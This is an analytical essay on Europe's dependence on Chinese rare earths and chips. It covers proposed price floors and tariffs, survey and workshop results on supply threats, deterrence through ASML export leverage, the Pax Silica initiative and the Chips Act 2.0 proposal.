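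Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said the controls aim to prevent Japan's "remilitarization" and any attempt to acquire nuclear weapons, according to Global Times' *Export controls on Japan aim to prevent 'remilitarization,' nuclear ambitions* (2026). The South China Morning Post's *China’s latest export controls against Japan a moderate measure* (2026) defended the June measures by pointing out that they named few companies. But naming few companies does little to help carmakers that cannot get magnet materials.

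Taiwan matters far more to Beijing than car duties, so Europe would not necessarily get the same treatment as Japan in an ordinary trade dispute. A long cut-off in Japan would still affect Europe, because Japan makes most of the magnets produced outside China. Japan has been paying for alternative supplies since 2011, after China first restricted rare earth exports to it, yet it still ran short fifteen years later.

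### Building supply outside China

Teer wants Europe, the rest of the G7 and partners such as South Korea and Australia to start by supporting mines and refineries with state loans, grants and shareholdings. A joint price floor would protect the new producers. If China flooded the market and the price fell below an agreed level, governments would pay producers the difference.

The United States and Japan already use price floors separately. The US Defense Department has guaranteed the American producer MP Materials $110 per kilogram for its neodymium and praseodymium for ten years. A Japanese state agency and the trading company Sojitz have promised to buy 5,000 tonnes of these metals a year from the Australian company Lynas until 2038, for at least $110 per kilogram. If the market price fell to $60 per kilogram, the Japanese buyers would pay $250 million a year above the market price.

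Once the new plants are running, Teer proposes moving the cost from taxpayers to the companies that buy the materials. Governments would put steep tariffs on Chinese materials and components, and public contracts would require "Europe and partner" content. Arms makers would eventually have to stop using Chinese materials. These measures would secure customers for the new plants, so governments could phase out the price floor.

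The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that meeting rare-earth demand outside China will require another $60 billion of public and private investment in mines, refineries and magnet plants there. Teer compares this with a loss of $1.5 trillion a year in Europe if China stopped supplies completely. That loss is a worst case, while the investment is a definite cost, but even a 4% chance of losing $1.5 trillion would justify the spending if it removed the danger.

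Teer does not estimate how much manufacturers would pay, which is the bigger gap in the calculation. Makers of cars, wind turbines and medical equipment already face cheap Chinese competition, and tariffs on materials would raise their costs further. In response, Teer proposes tariffs on Chinese finished goods too. These would pass much of the cost to consumers and make electric cars and wind turbines more expensive while the EU is trying to expand their use.

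China could also retaliate long before the new plants opened. Teer quotes the IEA as expecting existing and planned projects to meet only 20% of magnet demand outside China by 2035, and elsewhere gives figures that imply 30%. Either way, Europe would remain exposed for at least a decade. Teer therefore pairs the plan with threats of EU retaliation, including through the Anti-Coercion Instrument.

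Teer does not want governments to subsidise every industry that China dominates. That would risk the "Sovietisation" of Western economies, with the state running large parts of industry, taxpayers covering the losses and little innovation. For chips and chemicals, Teer would use tariffs and content rules instead, and let companies from the partner countries compete within the protected market. The G7 and its main partners produce almost 60% of the world's output, so that market could be competitive. But officials would still decide which countries and products qualified, and producers would lobby to keep their protection. Teer says the price floor should "preferably" be temporary but sets no date for ending it.

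According to EUISS, an industry panel at the paper's launch broadly agreed that Europe had moved too slowly. The panellists came from ASML and from two companies that could benefit from the subsidies, the chemicals company Solvay and the metals company Nyrstar. None came from a carmaker or turbine manufacturer, which would have to pay the higher prices.

Gallium is the most promising place to start. The world uses little of it, and Europe was still producing it in the mid-2010s. The Greek company Metlen plans to make 50 tonnes a year by 2028, about 5.5% of current world output. Magnets will take much longer, because Europe has no rare-earth mines and, in Teer's estimate, is unlikely to open any before the mid-2030s.

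## What the authors recommend for Europe

Even with a price floor, Europe would depend on Chinese materials for at least another decade, so Teer and the other authors also suggest ways to manage that dependence. They want Europe to hold technologies that other countries need, share the rest of the chip supply chain with allies, and threaten retaliation against anyone who cuts off supplies.

### The threats that worry the chip sector

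For *The EU Semiconductor Geopolitical Risk Survey* (2026), Teer and Pierre Sel of Institut Montaigne invited 237 people to score 20 threats over the period to late 2031, and 55 replied. They gave each threat two scores from 0 to 10, one for the danger to chip supplies and one for the danger to the competitiveness of Europe's chip sector. The table shows the leading threats, with separate averages for the 27 respondents from industry and the 11 officials.

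| Threat | Danger to | All | Industry | Officials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan Strait conflict | Supply | 8.20 | 8.11 | 8.36 |
| Export controls on materials | Supply | 7.96 | 7.33 | 9.00 |
| Export controls on chip technology | Supply | 7.47 | 7.59 | 7.00 |
| Lack of private capital | Competitiveness | 7.96 | 7.89 | 8.36 |
| Decline of chip-using industries | Competitiveness | 7.76 | 7.52 | 9.09 |
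| Shortage of skilled workers | Competitiveness | 7.55 | 7.04 | 8.45 |
| High energy and commodity prices | Competitiveness | 7.35 | 6.81 | 8.18 |

The questions did not say which country might impose the export controls. China is the most likely to withhold materials, while Europe depends heavily on the United States for chip designs and design software. If respondents had these countries in mind, officials worry much more about China than about the United States, and companies worry slightly more about the United States. Even with only 11 officials, one person could not have caused a two-point gap.

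Officials and industry disagreed most about the threat to supply from the decline of sectors that use chips, such as carmaking. Officials rated it 8.55 and industry rated it 5.19. Chipmakers may worry less because they can look for customers abroad if European carmakers decline.

Teer and Sel wanted each score to combine the probability of a threat with the damage it would do, but the instructions did not say so. One respondent may have given a Taiwan conflict a 10 because it would be disastrous, while another gave it a 3 because it seemed unlikely. Its score of 8.20 therefore does not mean that respondents expect a war. The unclear instructions also make it hard to compare the score for a possible war with the score for high energy prices, which Europe already has.

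The four highest scores for competitiveness all went to problems inside Europe. Teer and Sel conclude that subsidies and trade protection will probably achieve little unless Europe also becomes a better place to manufacture. They leave most remedies to other papers, but recommend tracking each risk monthly and holding regular crisis exercises for officials and companies.

### Autonomy or indispensability

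The EU has pursued both strategic autonomy and strategic indispensability. A government pursues autonomy by trying to secure its own supply of chips, so that it can act without relying on others, and indispensability by trying to hold technologies that others need, so that they hesitate to act against it. The EU's 2023 Chips Act aimed for 20% of world chip production by 2030, a target that a coalition of all 27 member states later called "unrealistic". The coalition wants Europe to develop more "control points" like ASML's EUV machines.

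CHIPDIPLO put the choice to fifty people at a Delphi workshop on 26 June 2025. The workshop was co-organised by Brainport Development, the development agency for the Eindhoven region, where ASML is based. Participants judged four scenarios for 2035, and 32 of them answered the final survey, at least half from the chip industry. Institut Montaigne's *Autonomy or Indispensability?* (2025), by Teer, Riccardo Bosticco and Antonio Calcara, reports their average scores on a scale from 1 to 10. The last two columns cover four crises: a Chinese embargo, an American embargo, a war over Taiwan and a war in Korea.

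| Scenario for 2035 | Europe's share of chip production | Achievable | Desirable | Protects Europe in a crisis | Deters a crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semiconductor fortress | 20% | 1.8 | 3.1 | 5.4 | 3.1 |
| Fortified critical sectors | 10% | 4.3 | 3.6 | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| Allied autonomy, European indispensability | 6% | 7.3 | 7.3 | 4.6 | 3.9 |
| Continent of chokepoints | 4% | 6.6 | 4.6 | 3.2 | 3.5 |

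In the fortress scenario, Europe builds its own complete supply chain, including AI chips that replace Nvidia's in European data centres. In the second scenario, it makes or stores enough chips to keep hospitals, armed forces, telecoms and power grids running for five years. In the last scenario, Europe protects ASML and a few other specialities but lets most manufacturing go elsewhere, while China's share of world chip production rises to 40%.

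Participants' preferred scenario combines European specialities with an allied supply chain. Europe keeps its monopoly on EUV machines and leads in photonic chips, which work with light. From 2026 it joins the United States, Japan and South Korea in moving legacy chips, raw materials and packaging (the final assembly of chips) out of China. Ordinary packaging goes to Southeast Asia and India, while Europe builds up advanced packaging. In exchange, Washington demands that European research institutes exclude Chinese researchers.

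Participants preferred measures that create demand. The allies would favour each other's products in public contracts, put joint tariffs on Chinese goods and lower tariffs among themselves. Subsidies would go mainly to raw materials, and perhaps to legacy chips and packaging, because wider subsidies could set the allies bidding against one another. Participants also wanted cheaper energy, more engineers, faster permits and a single European capital market. These priorities match the weaknesses that the 2026 respondents scored highly.

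Participants rejected full autonomy because of its cost and side effects. They said Europe would have to "act like China", with huge subsidies and strict rules to buy European. Protected firms would probably make worse and more expensive chips, which European carmakers would then have to use, and other countries would close their markets in return. New chip factories would not be enough, since Europe would still need packaging, memory chips and materials. Participants also disliked the five-year stockpiles because chips go out of date in storage.

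These are good arguments against a complete fortress, but the scenarios make autonomy look worse than necessary. ASML loses its EUV monopoly to a Chinese competitor by 2034 in both autonomy scenarios, while China still cannot make even advanced DUV machines in 2035 in both indispensability scenarios. Spreading European money thinly might weaken ASML, but it would not determine how fast Chinese engineers learn. One participant in the April 2025 workshop expected China to have its own EUV machines within ten years. A fairer test would have given ASML the same future in all four scenarios.

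The workshop also left out most of the industries that buy chips. The authors concede that carmakers, hospital suppliers and arms manufacturers might have cared more about guaranteed supply. Some participants from the chip sector wanted to guarantee their own supplies with multi-year stockpiles of raw materials. This was reasonable, since metals keep better than chips, but it suggests that support for autonomy depends on whose supplies are at risk.

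The achievability score of 7.3 is probably too high. The authors say Europe and its partners are "not even remotely on track" to move the vulnerable parts of the supply chain out of China. If they fail, Europe could end up in the chokepoint scenario, which participants thought nearly as likely but much less desirable.

### How Teer would deter Beijing

The Anti-Coercion Instrument allows the EU to restrict another country's trade and investment if that country uses economic pressure to change a decision by the EU or a member state. The Commission investigates, and the member states then decide by qualified majority whether coercion has taken place. The EU tries to negotiate before it imposes tariffs, limits on public contracts or other penalties.

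In the Chaillot Paper on raw materials, Teer wants the EU to "finally activate" the instrument if China enforces its suspended October 2025 rare-earth rules, or if Chinese export bans on Japanese industries harm Europe's economy. The second case fits the law badly, because China would be putting pressure on Japan rather than on the EU or one of its members. The procedure can also take months, so it is a poor response to a sudden cut-off. The threat of using it may still influence China, since weak demand in China makes the European market important to Chinese manufacturers.

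Teer also wants member states to threaten export controls on chip technology. China needs ASML's machines, spare parts and maintenance, and chipmakers use those machines to make about 90% of all chips. There is less evidence that Europe has leverage elsewhere. A 2024 study led by Rühlig found no other clear-cut European chokepoint. Teer cites another study that suggests there are more, and a third that counts 43 products for which China depends critically on Europe, though it defines "critical" loosely.

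Teer suspects that Europe has more leverage than these studies found, because company representatives sometimes mention other products that China cannot easily replace. The paper therefore proposes a Geoeconomic Office of Net Assessment, modelled on a Pentagon office that compares American forces with those of rivals. The new office would map who depends on whom, with help from staff lent by companies. This is one of the most useful proposals in the paper, and Europe should carry it out before making most of the threats, since it does not yet know what it could credibly withhold.

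Finally, Teer wants partners to retaliate together. Japan dominates photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical used in chipmaking. The United States leads in chip design, and South Korea, Taiwan and Japan make most memory chips. Under this approach, which Teer calls "escalate-to-deescalate", the partners would answer Chinese pressure with a threat serious enough to make Beijing back down.

### Whether the threats would work

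The workshop participants doubted that the EU could deter China even in their preferred scenario. They rated its ability to deter a Chinese embargo at only 4.5 out of 10, and a war over Taiwan at 3.2. In the fortress scenario, where Europe has little special leverage, the ratings were 3.7 and 2.2. By their estimates, a decade of building chokepoints and alliances would add about one point to each rating.

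The preferred scenario also scored only 4.6 for protecting Europe in a crisis, lower than the fortress. Its score for protection against a Chinese embargo fell from 6.5 before the discussion to 5.3 afterward, although not all the same people answered both times. Participants seem to have chosen it because it was affordable and good for business, not because they thought it would keep Europe safe.

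The surveyed chip executives are not experts in deterrence, and they were asked only whether the EU could prevent an embargo. A threat might still shorten or soften one. Teer points to January 2026, when Trump dropped a threat of extra tariffs over Greenland after the EU had threatened €93 billion of countermeasures. But Teer also thinks China tolerates far more economic pain than the United States, so the Greenland case is weak evidence of how Beijing would respond.

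If Europe had to carry out a threat to stop selling to China, ASML would lose one of its largest markets, perhaps for good. Europe could also run short of materials first, because many European manufacturers hold only small stocks, while Chinese factories could keep using the machines they own until they needed parts. Workshop participants feared that openly using chokepoints as leverage would itself provoke China to withhold materials.

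Europe can therefore credibly threaten to halt ASML's sales only in an extreme case, such as a complete cut-off of rare earths. Restricting access to the European market suits smaller disputes better, because the EU can raise tariffs in steps and remove them later. Tariffs would also spread the cost more widely than a halt to ASML's exports, which would mainly hurt one company and its suppliers. The Dutch government would also have to refuse the export licences on behalf of the rest of the EU.

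The MATCH Act could also deprive Europe of much of this leverage, because Europe cannot threaten to withhold exports that the United States has already banned. An American president might even relax the restrictions in exchange for something only the United States wanted.

### Washington as ally and risk

The preferred scenario depends on American cooperation for a decade. Participants saw this dependence as a danger and wanted Europe to keep some chokepoints that matter to Washington. They also advised against relying on any one ally for a vital product. Teer would choose raw-material projects with Japan, South Korea, Canada, Britain or Australia over equally good American ones.

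Countries often bargain hard with their allies, so Europe can sensibly both work with Washington and guard against it. But the other allies cannot replace American design software or AI chips soon. The participants rated their preferred scenario 4.5 for protection against an American embargo, one point below the fortress scenario. They voted before the EU accepted 15% American tariffs on many of its goods in August 2025. The authors admit the tariffs might have made an alliance with Washington less popular, though the later shortages of Chinese materials might have had the opposite effect.

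In June 2026 the EU joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure supply chains for AI, chips and the minerals they need. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents this as a way to work more closely with trusted partners and strengthen Europe's own technology. Germany, the Netherlands and Greece have also joined, according to SEMI Europe's *June EU Policy Brief* (2026). Other members include Japan, South Korea and India.

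Pax Silica's membership looks much like the coalition in the workshop scenario, but its commitments are far weaker. The workshop participants wanted joint tariffs, rules favouring partners' products and coordinated export controls. Paulic reported in *EU member states set to authorise Commission to have EU join US* that the Pax Silica declaration is not legally binding and leaves the EU free to make its own rules. The United States is equally free to make its own, and Congress is still preparing to override Dutch decisions about ASML even though the Netherlands is a member.

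According to Newswav's *The EU is set to join US-led chip alliance 'Pax Silica'*, France and several other governments questioned whether membership would limit the EU's control over exports and foreign investment, while Germany, Italy and the Netherlands wanted a united front towards Washington. Verfassungsblog's *Binding Without Debating* (2026) objects that the EU joined without a debate in the European Parliament or a published impact assessment. That is a fair complaint about such an important decision, even if the declaration is not binding.

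Chinese commentators have made an argument close to the French one. In *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (2026), Tao reported for Global Times that Ding Chun, who directs a centre for European studies at Fudan University, warned that Europe could face American extraterritorial rules and pressure to buy more American technology. Beijing has an interest in keeping Europe and the United States apart, but both risks are real and existed before Pax Silica. Washington could already apply its rules abroad through the Foreign Direct Product Rule, and the EU's trade deal with the United States already included buying at least $40 billion of American AI chips.

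*Pax Silica*, a paper from the Spanish think tank Elcano Royal Institute, argues that Europe bargains from a weak position because it has no coherent chip policy. Several European governments moved to join the Pax Silica initiative on their own before the EU did, which supports this argument.

### How the Chips Act 2.0 compares

The European Commission had proposed a new chip law, *Chips Act 2.0* (2026), on 3 June, three weeks before it announced the signing. The proposal would replace the 2023 law and names "indispensability, resilience and prosperity" among its aims. It would put more weight on demand than the old law, add support for photonics and speed up permits. Public bodies that buy equipment for critical infrastructure could consider security of supply as well as price.

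All of this resembles the workshop's advice, but that does not show that EUISS influenced the proposal. The Commission says the proposal helps carry out the 2025 declaration by all 27 governments. Industry and researchers had also asked for a stronger focus on demand, according to Science|Business' *Chips Act 2.0 hits right notes, what about budget*.

The proposal favours autonomy more than the participants did. Its top priority is a plant for AI chips and other semiconductors, which would be the first in the EU to combine leading-edge manufacturing with advanced packaging that joins several small chips into one unit. Pilot production could start between 2030 and 2033. Fifty-four members of the European Parliament had asked for something similar in March 2025. They supported indispensability, but also wanted Europe to design and make its own AI chips because it could no longer take access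 to foreign ones for granted.

The workshop does not settle whether they are right, because its participants rejected an entire European supply chain but never scored AI chips separately. One plant would cost far less than an entire supply chain and could reduce Europe's reliance on factories in Taiwan, which matters if the 2026 respondents are right about the greatest threat to supply. Europe would still not be independent, because the chips' designers would probably still use American software and the plant's customers would still need memory chips from Asia. The plant would also need enough buyers, which the Commission hopes new European data centres will provide.

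The results of the first Chips Act give some reason for caution. Governments and companies have committed more than €52 billion to production under the Act, but the Commission says in its own evaluation that European sovereignty "has not yet materially improved". It also found that growing chip firms still lack private capital, a problem that respondents to the 2026 survey considered the greatest threat to competitiveness.

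The push for European and partner products also exposes the EU to accusations of protectionism from China and others. In *EU* (2026), Global Trade Alert, an independent monitor of trade policy, rates three measures in the Chips Act 2.0 proposal as "likely harmful", including an incentive to use local content. Teer defends such measures as reciprocity. A Commission investigation found that 87% of Chinese public tenders for medical devices discriminated against imports, and the EU responded by shutting Chinese companies out of its larger tenders.

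Reciprocity is a good justification where China discriminates in the same market, but it does not cover the whole plan. The allies would still want to move chokepoints out of China even if Beijing opened every tender to foreigners. The defence for that part is that Europe would accept some protectionism and higher prices in return for safer supplies.

The Commission published the proposal without saying how much money would go with it, Science|Business reported. The amount depends partly on negotiations over the EU budget for 2028–34, and the law needs approval from the European Parliament and the member states.
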